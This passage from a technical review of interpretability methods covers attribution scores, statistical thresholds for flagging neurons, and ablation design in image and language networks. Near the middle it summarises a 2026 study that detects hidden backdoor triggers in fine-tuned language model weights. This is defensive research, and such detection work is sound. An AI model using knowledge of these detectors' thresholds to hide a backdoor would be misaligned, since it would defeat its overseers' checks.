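| Score | ImageNet classifier | Sentiment network |
|---|---|---|
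| Activation | 0.07 | 0.19 |
| Internal influence | 0.49 | −0.43 |
| Conductance | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| Gradient × activation | 0.92 | 0.99 |

Internal influence does badly on the sentiment network because it leaves out the size and sign of the change from the baseline. The network represents words as lists of mostly negative numbers, so many scores end up with the wrong sign.

This test favours gradient times activation by construction, and Dhamdhere and colleagues prefer conductance. The advantage is fair if the goal is to measure how much a network relies on one unit under zero ablation, because that is exactly what the test measures. It is a problem only if "importance" means something broader, such as a unit's share of the credit in a group. A separate weakness of the ImageNet test is that it examined only the ten filters that each score ranked highest for each image, so it compared the scores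 on different filters and could not detect important filters that a score had missed.

They also ablated several filters at once, in order of conductance. It took an average of 3.7 filters to change the network's prediction, and more than ten for only three of the 100 images. Ablating the top ten filters by internal influence changed only five predictions. They did not report this test for gradient times activation.

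In a third test, they averaged the scores by class, selected the highest-scoring filters, and trained a linear classifier on them to distinguish five classes. With ten filters, the classifier's accuracy averaged 82% for conductance, 76% for gradient times activation, 62% for internal influence and 49% for activation. These results show that the filters carry information about the classes, but they don't show that the original network uses it.

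Shrikumar and colleagues tested group ablation on a network that recognises handwritten digits. They set the 10% of neurons whose activations differed most from a black-image baseline to their baseline values, and compared the change in output with the sum of the neurons' scores. Conductance had almost the same error as the simple product of gradient and difference from baseline, and took about 40 times as long with ten steps. DeepLIFT, which passes differences from a baseline backwards through the network by fixed rules, had an error 8% lower in the first convolutional layer and 43% lower in the second. However, DeepLIFT can give different scores to two networks that compute the same function but differ in internal structure. Shrikumar and colleagues still advise against the simple product in most cases, because of saturation.

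The accuracy of the linear estimate varies a good deal between models. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, compared attribution patching with real patching on 14 combinations of language model and task, mostly for attention heads, the components that move information between tokens. For the five components with the largest true effects, the average error ranged from 7% to 69% of the spread of true effects. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) made a similar comparison, layer by layer, in two robot-control models. The estimates had a correlation of 0.946 with the real effects in GR00T N1.7, but in π0.5 the kind of change with the largest positive estimate had a negative effect.

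Zhang and Wang traced most of the error to the second-order term that the tangent line leaves out. For one unit, this term is ½(r − a)² times the second derivative of *m*, so doubling the distance to the replacement value roughly quadruples the error. The curvature came from the network's later response and had almost no relation to the unit's own activation function (a correlation of 0.04). Calculating the second-order term takes one extra backward pass. Including it reduced the error by 56–67% for neurons measured before the activation function but only by 2–7% for neurons measured after it. They take the small gain to mean that the output is nearly linear in a neuron's value after the activation function, but it could also mean that the remaining error there is not quadratic.

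### Relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts with the output and divides it among the units of the layer below, then repeats this layer by layer. If unit *j* has relevance Rⱼ, a unit *i* below it receives:

Rᵢ←ⱼ = Rⱼ × aᵢwᵢⱼ / Σₖ aₖwₖⱼ

Here wᵢⱼ is the weight from *i* to *j*, and the sum runs over all units that feed into *j*. A unit's relevance is the total it receives from the layer above, so a unit is relevant if it contributes to other relevant units, as *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (2019) explains. *Pruning by Explaining* (2019) uses these relevance scores to decide which neurons and filters to delete, and notes that computing them takes about as long as an ordinary backward pass.

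The method assumes that relevance is conserved, so each layer's total should equal that of the layer above. In the waterfall example, the filters contribute 0, 3, 2 and 2, but a bias of −4.5 reduces the margin to 2.5. Counting the bias as a contributor leaves the filters' scores unchanged. If the bias is not counted, the 2.5 is divided among the filters in proportion to their contributions, which gives 0, 1.07, 0.71 and 0.71. The ranking is the same, but only the first set of scores equals the effects of zero ablation.

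*Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* also describes a rule that counts only positive contributions, so a unit that only lowers the output gets no relevance. Other rules keep the negative values. *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (2022) ranked filters with such a rule and found that deactivating those with negative relevance usually made the network more confident in its prediction.

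*RelP* (2025) applies relevance propagation to language models by replacing the gradients in attribution patching with LRP's coefficients. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) apply this method to single neurons. They calculate gradients in a simplified copy of the model that gives the same output on the current input but treats certain quantities, including the attention weights, as constants. Where the model multiplies two signals, they halve the gradient so that the total relevance stays the same from layer to layer.

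This can help with saturation because the copy replaces an activation function's slope with the ratio of its output to its input, which stays above zero when the curve flattens. In the saturation example, the ratio is 1/2, so the score is 2 × 1/2 = 1, which is correct.

Arora and colleagues needed one backward pass per input to compute this score, compared with ten for the path method they tested. In Llama 3.1 8B, about 200 neurons chosen by this score reproduced nearly all of the model's preference for the right verb form when the other neurons were held at their means. The copy holds attention weights constant, an assumption that is false for many ablations because removing a neuron can change those weights. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) therefore uses these scores only to generate hypotheses, then tests the neurons by intervention.

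### Shapley values

A Shapley value is a unit's average effect over many versions of the network in which different sets of other units are missing. The idea comes from game theory, where it divides a group's reward among the players. Ghorbani and Zou (2020), in *Neuron Shapley*, define the value of a unit *u* as:

φ(u) = average over all orderings of [V(S with u added) − V(S)]

The Shapley value of a unit *u* is the average of *V*(*S* ∪ {*u*}) − *V*(*S*) over all orderings of the units. *S* contains the units that come before *u* in a given ordering, and *V*(*S*) is the network's performance when every unit outside *S* is held at its mean. The Shapley value is the only way to divide up the total performance that gives zero to units with no effect in any combination, gives equal values to interchangeable units, and gives each unit the sum of its separate values when two performance measures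 are added together.

In the waterfall example, each filter adds the same amount to the margin whichever others are present, so the Shapley values with zero as the replacement are again 0, 3, 2 and 2. In the example with two units and a saturated output, whichever unit is added first contributes 1 and the other contributes nothing, so each has a Shapley value of 0.5. A unit can therefore have a high Shapley value even if the intact network does not need it.

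The number of evaluations needed to calculate exact Shapley values grows exponentially with the number of units. Ghorbani and Zou instead estimated these values for the 17,216 filters of Inception-v3, an image classifier, by sampling random orderings of the filters and concentrating on those near the boundary of the top 100. They also stopped measuring once removing filters had pushed the network's accuracy below a threshold, and treated all further effects as zero. Removing about 10% of the filters at random was enough to ruin the network, so in practice the values describe networks missing only a small share of their filters.

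Even with these shortcuts, the calculation took 21 hours on 100 machines and about 45 million forward passes. Ghorbani and Zou report a similar amount of computation for conductance, but they computed it separately for each filter. Shrikumar and colleagues' formula needs one backward pass per step for all the filters together, so the same 100 images and 50 steps would take about 5,000 passes.

The Shapley values identified filters that mattered. Ablating the top 10 reduced accuracy from 74% to 38%, and ablating the top 20 reduced it to 8%, while ablating 20 random filters made no difference. Accuracy fell to chance after ablating the top 30 filters by Shapley value, or about twice as many by conductance. For the class "carousel", ablating ten class-specific filters left accuracy at 20% when they were chosen by Shapley value and 64% when they were chosen by conductance, although each figure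 is based on only 25 images. This comparison favours Shapley values, much as the earlier one favoured gradient times activation, because Ghorbani and Zou calculated the values from the network's accuracy with groups of filters missing and then tested them by removing groups of filters and measuring accuracy.

Larger models require coarser units or stronger assumptions. *Who Does What in Deep Learning?* (2025) calculates Shapley values in a language model with 56 billion parameters, but for whole subnetworks called "experts" rather than single neurons. In *NEAT*, Kavuri, Shroff and Mishra (2025) score single neurons, but save time by averaging the examples of a concept, such as hate speech, into one list of numbers. They feed this list to the model and zero each neuron once. They then send the altered layer's output straight to the model's final step, so the score omits any effect that passes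 through the layers in between.

### Contribution decomposition

Melander and colleagues use contributions to find units that work together. Their method, contribution decomposition (CODEC), starts with a path score that has the same formula as conductance. They applied it to ResNet-50 on 50,000 images, with the highest logit as the output, and added up each filter's positive contributions. They then trained a sparse autoencoder, a network that learns to rebuild its input from a few components, to find "modes", groups of filters that tend to contribute together.

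In every layer Melander and colleagues examined, contributions were concentrated in fewer filters than activations were. Contributions also led to more precise ablations. For each class, the researchers found the mode that best matched it and removed the filters with the most weight in that mode. Modes based on contributions required fewer removals to eliminate a class than modes based on activations. For example, removing 2% of filters greatly reduced accuracy on black widow spiders and left other classes largely unaffected.

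Computing the path score with ten steps took 4.1 hours for all the images, compared with 1.3 hours for a version of gradient times activation. Melander and colleagues prove that the two scores are identical in a linear network, so the extra time is useful only where the network is nonlinear.

Melander and colleagues also applied the method to ViT-B, a vision transformer. They treated each position in the token vectors as a unit and summed its contributions over all tokens. In the deeper half of the network, ablating the units in activation-based modes hurt other classes more than the class the mode matched. Ablating those in contribution-based modes hurt the matching class more, and this effect grew stronger towards the last layers. They conclude that the most active features in late layers become inhibitory, meaning they carry information about a class but push the output away from it.

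The evidence for inhibition is indirect. It comes from comparing the damage to the matching class with the damage to other classes, in six trials per layer, each with ten classes and ten images per class. A feature that helps every class, but helps the matching class least, would produce the same pattern. A more direct test would be to ablate the most active features and check whether the logit of the matching class rises.

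## Deciding which scores are unusually high

Some units will rank highest even in a network whose units are all alike. Before ablating anything, researchers have to decide how high a score must be to flag a unit, and the rule they choose can change the number flagged from none to thousands.

### Rules for flagging units

The simplest rule flags the *k* units with the highest scores, such as the top ten filters or the top 1% of neurons. This makes scoring methods easy to compare, because each one flags the same number of units. But the rule always flags *k* units, whether the network contains hundreds of specialised units or none.

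A fixed cut-off, such as a selectivity index above 0.3, flags no units if none score above it. But the right cut-off depends on the setting. An index of 0.3 is weaker evidence from 20 images than from 20,000, and a cut-off that suits mean pooling may be far too low for maximum pooling.

A z-score adapts to the scores at hand by measuring how far a unit lies from the average unit:

z = (score − mean of all scores) / standard deviation of all scores

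A common method is to flag units with a z-score above 3, but this can miss extreme units because their scores inflate the standard deviation. Suppose ten filters score 1, 2, 2, 3, 3, 3, 4, 4, 20 and 20. The mean is 6.2 and the standard deviation is 7.0, so the two filters at 20 have z-scores of only 2.0. With ten units, no z-score can exceed 3, however extreme the unit.

A median-based rule avoids this problem. It uses the median absolute deviation (MAD), which is the median distance of the scores from their own median:

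robust z = (score − median) / (1.4826 × MAD)

The constant makes the result match an ordinary z-score when the scores follow a normal distribution. In the example, the median is 3 and the MAD is 1, so the filters that score 20 have a robust z of 11.5. The rule fails if more than half of the units have the same score, as can happen in a layer with many dead units, because the MAD is then zero. It also flags too many units when the scores have a long upper tail.

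Both kinds of z-score compare a unit only with other units, so if half of a layer's units respond strongly to faces, none of them will have an unusually high z-score.

Mixture clustering looks for a separate group of high scores. One way to do this is to fit two bell curves to the scores and calculate the probability that a score *s* belongs to the upper one:

P(high | s) = π₁N₁(s) / [π₀N₀(s) + π₁N₁(s)]

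N₀ and N₁ are the heights of the lower and upper curves at *s*, and π₀ and π₁ are the shares of units in each. A researcher might flag units with a probability above 0.9. However, two curves often fit a single lopsided distribution better than one does, so a good fit is weak evidence that the network has two kinds of unit.

### Clustering images to find anomalous filters

Dou, Mu and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Model Overfitting in CNNs via GMM Clustering*, used mixture clustering in another way. They clustered each filter's responses to different images instead of clustering the scores of different filters. For every image, they reduced the filter's feature map to two numbers, then fitted a mixture of bell curves to the resulting points. They chose the number of clusters K that gave the highest Calinski–Harabasz (CH) index, which for N images is:

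CH = [spread between clusters / (K − 1)] / [spread within clusters / (N − K)]

In most filters, the images formed clusters of fairly similar size. In a few, nearly all the images were close to zero and a handful were far from it. These filters resemble the artificial unit described earlier, which activates on a single image.

Dou and colleagues called a filter anomalous if more than 20% of its clusters were small, its CH index exceeded the layer's average, and its activation was not far below the layer's average. They counted these filters in small classifiers at their best, and again after the classifiers had begun to overfit, fitting details of the training images that do not generalise. The overfitted version had more anomalous filters in all eight comparisons. In an AlexNet trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the count rose from 12 to 55. On CIFAR-100, which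 has a hundred classes, it rose only from 32 to 36.

Zeroing a single anomalous filter did less damage than zeroing a random one in all six combinations of network and dataset. In AlexNet on CIFAR-10, accuracy changed by +0.01 percentage points for anomalous filters and −0.87 for random ones. The rule therefore found filters that the networks relied on less than usual, so a unit can be a clear outlier without being important.

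Dou and colleagues also conclude that discarding anomalous filters improves generalisation, but their evidence is weaker. Average accuracy rose in only two of the six combinations, by at most 0.03 points, and it fell by almost 2 points in LeNet-5, the oldest of the three designs. The cut-offs also changed between experiments. A small cluster could contain up to 100 images when they counted filters but only 50 when they removed filters, and the minimum activation rose from 0.2 to 0.5 times the layer's average. They add that stricter rules might give better results, and they left out larger datasets because too few filters met the conditions. Fixing the cut-offs in advance and testing them on networks not used to choose them would make the results more convincing.

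### False alarms among thousands of scores

A layer with 512 filters and a dataset with 10 classes give 5,120 scores. If no filter is related to any class and the scores follow a normal distribution, each score has a probability of 0.00135 of exceeding z = 3, so 5,120 × 0.00135 ≈ 7 scores will exceed it by chance on average. The highest will typically be about 3.7. Correlations between filters do not change the expected number of false alarms, but they make them cluster, so that many datasets have none and a few have dozens.

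Whether seven false alarms matter depends on how many filters truly prefer the class. If 50 do and all of them exceed the cut-off, about 12% of the flags are false. If only five do, more than half are false.

A score's p-value is the chance of getting a score at least as high if the unit had no relation to the class. The Bonferroni correction divides the acceptable error rate by the number of tests, so with 5,120 scores and a rate of 5%, a unit needs a p-value below 0.00001, or a z-score of about 4.3, to be flagged. This keeps the chance of one or more false flags below 5%, but it misses many units that are related to the class and have moderate scores.

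The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure instead limits the false discovery rate, the expected share of flags that are false. It sorts the *m* p-values from lowest to highest and finds the largest rank *j* for which:

pⱼ ≤ jα / m

The procedure then flags the units ranked 1 to *j*. With α = 5% and 5,120 scores, the 50th-ranked unit needs a p-value of at most 0.00049, or a z-score of about 3.3. If only one unit had a high score, it would need a z-score of 4.3, the same as under Bonferroni. The cut-off therefore becomes more lenient as more units have high scores.

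The table shows what each rule does when all 5,120 scores are noise.

| Rule | Flags when every score is noise |
|---|---|
| Top 1% | 51 |
| p-value below 0.05, uncorrected | about 256 |
| z-score or robust z above 3 | about 7 |
| Bonferroni at 5% | none in about 95% of datasets |
| Benjamini–Hochberg at 5% | none in about 95% of datasets |

*Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks* (2021) compares groups of neurons with random groups from the same network, then applies the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure to the resulting p-values. With α = 5%, the p-value cut-off was 0.025. The paper notes that the method relies on independent tests. The procedure's control of the false discovery rate also holds under some kinds of positive correlation, but units that share inputs may not meet either condition.

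In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis, without a correction, found brain regions that seemed to respond to the emotions in the pictures. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) reproduces the error in an untrained BERT language model with random weights. Among the directions of greatest variation in each layer's activations, some correlated with whether a film review was positive at p < 0.05. These correlations were individually weak, and according to the paper, a correction should remove them.

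### Why the highest scores shrink on new data

A unit can reach the top of a ranking because its true score is high or because the particular images happened to favour it. Usually both contribute, and the luck will not repeat. If each score is a true value plus random noise, the reliability of the scores is:

ρ = variance of true values / (variance of true values + variance of noise)

When the true values and the noise are both normal, a unit's expected score on a new set of images of the same size is:

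mean + ρ × (old score − mean)

If the scores have a mean of 0 and a reliability ρ of 0.5, a unit that scored 4 should score about 2 the next time. If the scores are pure noise, ρ is 0 and the highest-scoring unit is expected to score the mean the next time.

Researchers can estimate the reliability of the scores by splitting the images into two random halves, scoring every unit on each half and correlating the two sets of scores. Because each set uses only half the images, the correlation *r* understates the reliability of scores from the full set of images. The Spearman–Brown formula, 2r/(1 + r), corrects for this, so a correlation of 0.5 between halves gives a reliability of 0.67. To avoid exaggerating the scores of flagged units, researchers can use one half to choose the units and report their scores on the other.

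*Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) uses a related check for differences between groups of examples. It splits the examples into odd-numbered and even-numbered halves, requires the difference to have the same sign in both, and ranks the differences by the smaller of the two values. The ranking does most of the filtering, since pure noise has the same sign in both halves half of the time. The paper introduces the check because its examples may share topics, templates or sources. But an odd–even split can put two near-copies in different halves, which makes the halves too likely to agree. Splitting by topic or source would be a stricter test.

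Split-half agreement can also apply to the flagged set, where the usual measure is the Jaccard index, which is the IoU formula applied to units instead of pixels. Two random selections of 1% of the units have an expected index of about 0.005.

*RACE* (2026) measures how this overlap grows with the number of examples. It ranks a language model's neurons using different numbers of programming problems and compares the neurons flagged each time with those flagged using all 378 problems. For the top 1% of neurons in the feed-forward layers, the index was 0.58 with 10 problems, 0.71 with 50 and 0.82 with 100. An index of 0.58 means that the two sets share about 73% of their neurons. These figures are somewhat inflated because each smaller set of problems is part of the full set. Flagging more neurons also raised the index, which was 0.67 for the top 10% with 10 problems.

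Using more data to choose units leaves less for testing them. *Representation Redistribution in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) shows this trade-off for sparse autoencoder features, with a fixed total of 15 variants split between selection and evaluation. When the number used for selection rose from 3 to 10, the overlap between independently selected sets rose from 0.39 to 0.65. But measurement reliability was highest, at 0.80, with 5 variants for selection and 10 for evaluation, and fell to 0.68 when those numbers were reversed.

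*Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (2026) tests stability with the bootstrap, which randomly resamples the dataset with replacement. It treats a mean Jaccard index below 0.7 as a warning that the flagged set depends too much on which examples are included. The 0.7 threshold is a convention, and a high index does not validate a score. For example, *Faithfulness to Refusal* (2026) describes selectors whose choices barely change between two text collections because fixed weight statistics or overall activation size dominate their scores.

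### Null models

The normal distribution is a poor guide to many scores. The selectivity index cannot exceed 1 when activations are non-negative, for example, and units that are inactive on most images often have high values. A null model replaces the theoretical distribution with one that researchers generate themselves, by destroying the effect they are looking for and repeating the whole analysis. After *B* repetitions, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calculates the p-value as:

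p = (1 + number of null scores at least as high as the real one) / (B + 1)

Adding 1 to the numerator and denominator of the p-value counts the real score as one more draw from the null distribution, which keeps the p-value from being zero. If none of 100 null scores reaches the real one, p is 1/101, or about 0.01. With 20 null scores, the lowest possible p-value is 1/21, or about 0.048.

The easiest null model to build uses shuffled labels. The researcher randomly reassigns the class labels and recomputes the scores from the same activations, which is quick because the network does not have to run again. If a unit scores higher with the real labels than with nearly all the shuffled ones, its activations are related to the labels in a way that chance would rarely produce.

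Shuffling the class labels is useful for cases like the artificial unit that activates on one image out of 1,000. The active image still belongs to some class after any shuffle, so the unit's selectivity index for its best class stays at 1. Every null score therefore ties with the real one, and the p-value is 1, the highest possible.

Shuffling the labels does not rule out a confounding feature. If most waterfall photographs are bluish, a unit that responds to blue will pass the test for waterfalls.

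Comparing the trained network with one that has random weights tests whether training is responsible for the scores. The random network has the same architecture and is given the same images, but it has learned nothing. Its units have no one-to-one counterparts in the trained network, so the comparison has to use a summary, such as the highest score in a layer or the share of units above a cut-off.

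Researchers can also destroy less than everything:

- Jang, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Number-selective units can spontaneously arise in untrained deep neural networks*, shuffled the weights within each convolutional layer of a trained AlexNet. This preserves the sizes of the trained weights and destroys only their arrangement.
- Resetting a single block of layers tests what that block adds.
- A checkpoint from partway through training shows whether the effect appears early or late.
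- Rotating a layer's activations at random preserves the information that a linear classifier can read from the layer as a whole but mixes the individual units. This null tests whether the information lines up with single units.

With thousands of scores, 100 repetitions may be too few. No p-value can be lower than 0.0099, so the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure at 5% would flag none of 5,120 scores unless at least 1,014 of them reached that minimum. Westfall and Young's method needs far fewer repetitions. It records the highest of the 5,120 scores in each shuffled dataset and compares every real score with those maxima. The scores need to be on a common scale, or the maxima will come mostly from the noisiest units.

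*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* applies random-weight nulls to probes, which are simple classifiers trained on all the activations in a layer. In BERT, probes for the sentiment of film reviews beat random guessing by a wide margin in every layer. None did significantly better than probes on 100 versions of BERT with random weights, although the gap grew in later layers. Probes for parts of speech, such as noun and verb, beat those on the random networks only in the middle layers. The paper warns against concluding that the other layers lack this information. Much of it is already present in the list of numbers that represents each input word, and it survives random layers.

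Another experiment used a small language model, Pythia-160m, to predict the latitude and longitude of places from their names. The researchers randomised the layers but kept the trained word representations, which alone accounted for about 45% of the variation in location. With random layers, this fell to about 38% by the end of the network. The trained layers did slightly better than the random ones, and clearly better in the final layers. Training the layers therefore helped, but by far less than a comparison with random guessing would have suggested.

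### The case of the number-selective units

The longest-running dispute about flagged units concerns a network that seemed to have a sense of number. In *Number detectors spontaneously emerge in a deep neural network*, Nasr, Viswanathan and Nieder (2019) trained a convolutional network to recognise objects in photographs. They then showed it 336 images of 1 to 30 dots, with seven images for each combination of 16 numbers and three image types. One type had dots of random size and spacing, another kept the total dot area and density constant, and the third used various shapes within an outline of constant size.

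They treated each position in the last layer's 768 feature maps as a separate unit, which made 37,632 units. They then ran a two-way analysis of variance (ANOVA) on each unit to test whether its average response depended on number, on image type, or on an interaction between the two, meaning that the effect of number varied with image type. A unit counted as number-selective if number had a significant effect (p < 0.01) and neither image type nor the interaction did. This rule flagged 3,601 units, or 9.6%. Each responded most to a preferred number and less to others, much like neurons in the monkey brain.

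Zhang and Wu (2020), in *On Numerosity of Deep Neural Networks*, challenged the result. They repeated the test with more images and found that the share of number-selective units dropped to about 2% with 20 images per combination and to zero with 80. In the same architecture with random weights, the original test flagged 12.8% of the units, more than in the trained network. That share also fell quickly as they added images. They concluded that the number-selective units resulted from testing so many units with too few images.

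The untrained network does show that such units can arise without training on photographs. Sample size is a less convincing explanation, because the number of units does not affect each unit's chance of passing. A unit whose activation is unrelated to the images has about a 0.01 × 0.99 × 0.99, or 0.98%, chance of meeting all three conditions, however many images are used. This would give about 370 units, a tenth of what Nasr and colleagues found. Activations do not exactly satisfy the assumptions of an ANOVA, which could raise the false-alarm rate, but probably not tenfold.

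The fall to zero is also hard to explain by chance alone, since about 1% of unresponsive units should keep passing however many images there are. The requirement that image type have no significant effect is a better explanation. A larger sample can detect smaller effects, so a unit that responds strongly to number and very slightly to dot size will pass with seven images per combination and fail with 80. Passing with the smaller sample therefore doesn't show that image type has no effect on the unit.

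In a control experiment, Zhang and Wu trained the same architecture to report the number of dots, and 68.4% of its units met the criterion. About 60% still did with 100 images per combination, so units can pass the test with large samples. But this network had learned to give the same answer for all three types of image, which favored units that respond regardless of image type. The object-recognition network had no such training. A fairer criterion would limit the effect of image type relative to the effect of number, instead of requiring that image type have no detectable effect.

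A follow-up by Nasr and Nieder (2021), *Spontaneous representation of numerosity zero in a deep neural network*, used 600 images with zero to four dots, or 40 per combination if divided evenly. The share of number-selective units was still 10.5% in the trained network and 16.9% before training. The design differed from Zhang and Wu's in having fewer numbers and including blank images, which are easy to tell from the rest. The untrained units' preferences were concentrated at the extremes of the range, which suggests that many of them simply respond more, or less, as the number of dots grows. Their average responses were also much more variable, with a standard error of 0.35 compared with 0.043 after training.

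*Learning from Natural Images Untangles Number Sense* (Cho, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern in AlexNet. The share of number-selective units was 7.7% without training and 5.7% after training on photographs. Training made the tuning much sharper, raising the average selectivity index from 0.569 to 0.948. But when a simple classifier used the layer's activations to judge which of two images had more dots, its accuracy was hardly higher with the trained network (85.4%) than with the untrained one (84.5%).

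The difference between the trained and untrained networks was larger on a harder task. Cho and colleagues used pairs of images of black and white dots, and the task was to pick the image with the higher proportion of white dots. In every pair, that image had fewer white dots in total. Accuracy was 49.9% in the untrained network, no better than guessing, and 60.6% in the trained one. In all 12 architectures, training also made the activity patterns for number and proportion more distinct from each other. The count of number-selective units does not reflect these changes, and falls slightly with training.

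Units in untrained networks can be selective for much more complex things than number. *Face detection in untrained deep neural networks* reports units in a randomly initialised AlexNet that respond selectively to faces, and *Invariance of object detection in untrained deep neural networks* reports the same for categories such as monitors, beds and chairs.

The tuning in these cases is real, but training did not produce it. High scores caused by sampling noise disappear when researchers score the same units on new images. Tuning in an untrained network can persist on new images and pass a test with shuffled labels, so only a comparison with untrained networks can show that it did not come from learning. This comparison tests only where the tuning came from. A trained network may still rely on a response that its architecture would have produced without training, because later layers can learn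 to use whatever signals reach them.

### Thresholds that do not carry over

A cut-off that works for one network may fail for another that was trained differently. When Leavitt and Morcos trained ResNet18, an image classifier, so that its units were less selective, its test accuracy on Tiny ImageNet rose by more than 2%. A fixed cut-off on the selectivity index would flag fewer units in the more accurate network, although the classes and images were the same.

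Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, measured a similar problem with scores for words in a language model's vocabulary. The scores estimate how strongly further training (fine-tuning) changed the model's treatment of each word, and unusually high ones may indicate a hidden trigger phrase. But the raw scores from two unrelated, harmless fine-tunes of the same model had a correlation of 0.78. The raw scores depended mostly on the original model, so ranking words by them would pick out mostly the same words for every fine-tune of that model.

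Khilar compared each word's score with that word's mean and standard deviation across several harmless fine-tunes. To keep words with almost no variation from getting enormous z-scores, he set the minimum standard deviation at the 20th percentile across all words. He then set the alarm threshold at the highest value from any held-out harmless model.

This threshold gave no false alarms on models trained with the usual settings. When Khilar added two harmless models trained at a quarter of the usual learning rate, both exceeded the threshold, by 5% and 6%, giving two false alarms among six harmless models. Rescaling each model's weight changes to a typical size removed both. With only six models, however, seeing no false alarms is still compatible with a true rate as high as 39%.

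## Removing a flagged unit and measuring the damage

An ablation experiment runs a network on the same inputs twice, once as trained and once with a flagged unit held at a replacement value. How to interpret the difference in output depends on the replacement value, the outcome measure and the controls.

A careful experiment has six steps:

1. Freeze the flagged set. Write down the units, the class or behaviour that each should affect, and the outcome measure before looking at any test results.
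2. Choose the replacement value. If it is an average, also choose the reference inputs from which to compute it.
3. Run a sham change, which uses the same code as the ablation but should leave the output as it was.
4. Ablate the flagged units on held-out inputs, meaning inputs that played no part in selecting them.
5. Do the same to matched random controls, which are equally many randomly chosen units from the same layers.
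6. Compare the damage, correcting for the number of units tested.

Held-out inputs should also come from different sources than the inputs used to select the units. *Concentrated Causal Influence, Distributed Diagnostic Information* (Zhao, Sun and colleagues, 2026) studied models that judge from speech whether a person is cognitively impaired. The neurons were selected using recordings of some people and tested on recordings of others. If the same people had been in both sets, the neurons might have scored highly because they responded to particular voices.

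Reference inputs matter less in this respect, because they supply only an average. Kousar and Zia (2026), in *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision*, ablated whole blocks of image classifiers and took their averages from 256 of the 50,000 test images. Leaving out all the images they had used as references changed no effect by more than 0.024 percentage points. But very small reference sets are a problem. Li and Janson point out that if, for example, only one prompt has a 20th token, the "mean" activation at that position is that prompt's own activation, so replacing the activation with the mean removes nothing.

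### Zero, means and filter B

In the waterfall example, setting filter B to zero lowers the average margin from 2.5 to −0.5. Setting B to 2.5, its mean on other images, lowers the margin only to 2.0. The first result suggests that the network depends on B to recognise waterfalls, while the second suggests that it hardly depends on B at all.

The results differ because most of B's activation is present on every image, and this constant part works like a bias. An engineer could delete B, raise the bias from −4.5 to −2.0, and get the same margin of 2.0. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) likewise notes that zero ablation of an attention head removes both its mean and its variation around the mean, while mean ablation removes only the variation.

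Both measurements are correct. Zero ablation shows what would happen if B stopped working, and mean ablation shows how much the network uses B's information about the image. Researchers who flag a unit because it responds to a class usually want the mean-ablation measurement.

The result of mean ablation also depends on which images go into the mean:

| Replacement for B | Value | Average margin on waterfall images |
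|---|---|---|
| None | 3.0 | 2.5 |
| Zero | 0 | −0.5 |
| Mean on other images | 2.5 | 2.0 |
| Mean on an equal mix of both | 2.75 | 2.25 |
| Mean on waterfall images | 3.0 | 2.5 |
| Value from a randomly chosen other image | 2.5 on average | 2.0 on average |

B appears to have no effect when the mean is taken over waterfall images alone, but a perfect waterfall detector would also appear to have no effect. Testing whether a unit helps the network recognise a class requires a reference set that includes other classes.

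The reference images should otherwise resemble the test images. Kousar and Zia ran one of their classifiers on larger images than usual. When they recomputed the means at the new size, ablating a block did 0.23 points more damage on average than an equally large scrambled change. When they reused the means from the smaller images, this difference disappeared.

### How a replacement can mislead the later layers

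Replacing a unit's activation can do damage beyond removing information, because later layers may receive a value that the unit never produced during training. Zero is an ordinary value for a ReLU filter that is inactive on most images, but not for a filter whose activation never falls below 2. Replacing an activation with its mean can cause the same problem. A unit that is at 0 on half the images and at 10 on the rest has a mean of 5, a value it never takes.

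Resampling avoids this problem by replacing the unit's activation with its activation on another, randomly chosen input. The unit does produce this value on a real input, but the value may conflict with the rest of the layer. For example, if the original image shows a waterfall and a waterfall filter gets its value from a picture of a kitchen, later layers receive evidence for a waterfall from some filters and evidence against it from this one.

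Li and Janson call the loss of information "deletion" and the insertion of misleading information "spoofing". They illustrate the difference with a classifier that has two possible inputs, two labels and one component that tells the inputs apart. Without the component's information, the classifier can do no better than give each label a probability of 0.5, for a loss of log 2, or about 0.69. If the component instead takes the value it would have for the other input, the classifier gives the wrong label a probability of 1 and the loss is infinite.

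Resampling also makes larger changes than mean ablation. If a unit's activations have variance σ², the average squared change is σ² under mean ablation and 2σ² under resampling, which replaces each activation with an independent one. The typical change is therefore √2 (about 1.4) times as large. In Kousar and Zia's smallest model, resampling did significantly more damage than mean ablation in seven of the 12 blocks and significantly less in none. The ranking of the blocks hardly changed (correlation 0.96).

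Almost any ablation creates a combination of activations that the network has never produced, because, as Li and Janson note, a neuron's value can usually be worked out from the other neurons in its layer. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) finds unfamiliar combinations like these across a wide range of methods and argues that they can be harmless or harmful, depending on how later layers treat them. An unfamiliar combination does not by itself invalidate a result, but it is a reason to try a second replacement value.

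### Modal ablation

Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama, in *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads*, proposed replacing a neuron's activation with its most common value, which they call peak ablation. They sort the neuron's activations into narrow bins and use the midpoint of the fullest bin. The idea is that a neuron has a default activation when the input contains nothing relevant to it, so returning the neuron to that value should remove the information it carries and add little noise.

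They tested this on neurons in attention layers by ablating a random half of them. The table shows the remaining accuracy and its spread over three random selections.

| Replacement | Mistral 7B (language) | OPT 1.3B (language) | ViT (images) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.1% | 55.1% | 80.3% |
| Peak | 51.3 ± 0.1% | 44.5 ± 0.2% | 47.7 ± 3.6% |
| Mean | 49.7 ± 0.7% | 42.4 ± 1.8% | 48.7 ± 5.4% |
| Zero | 48.0 ± 0.5% | 41.8 ± 2.8% | 48.7 ± 2.5% |

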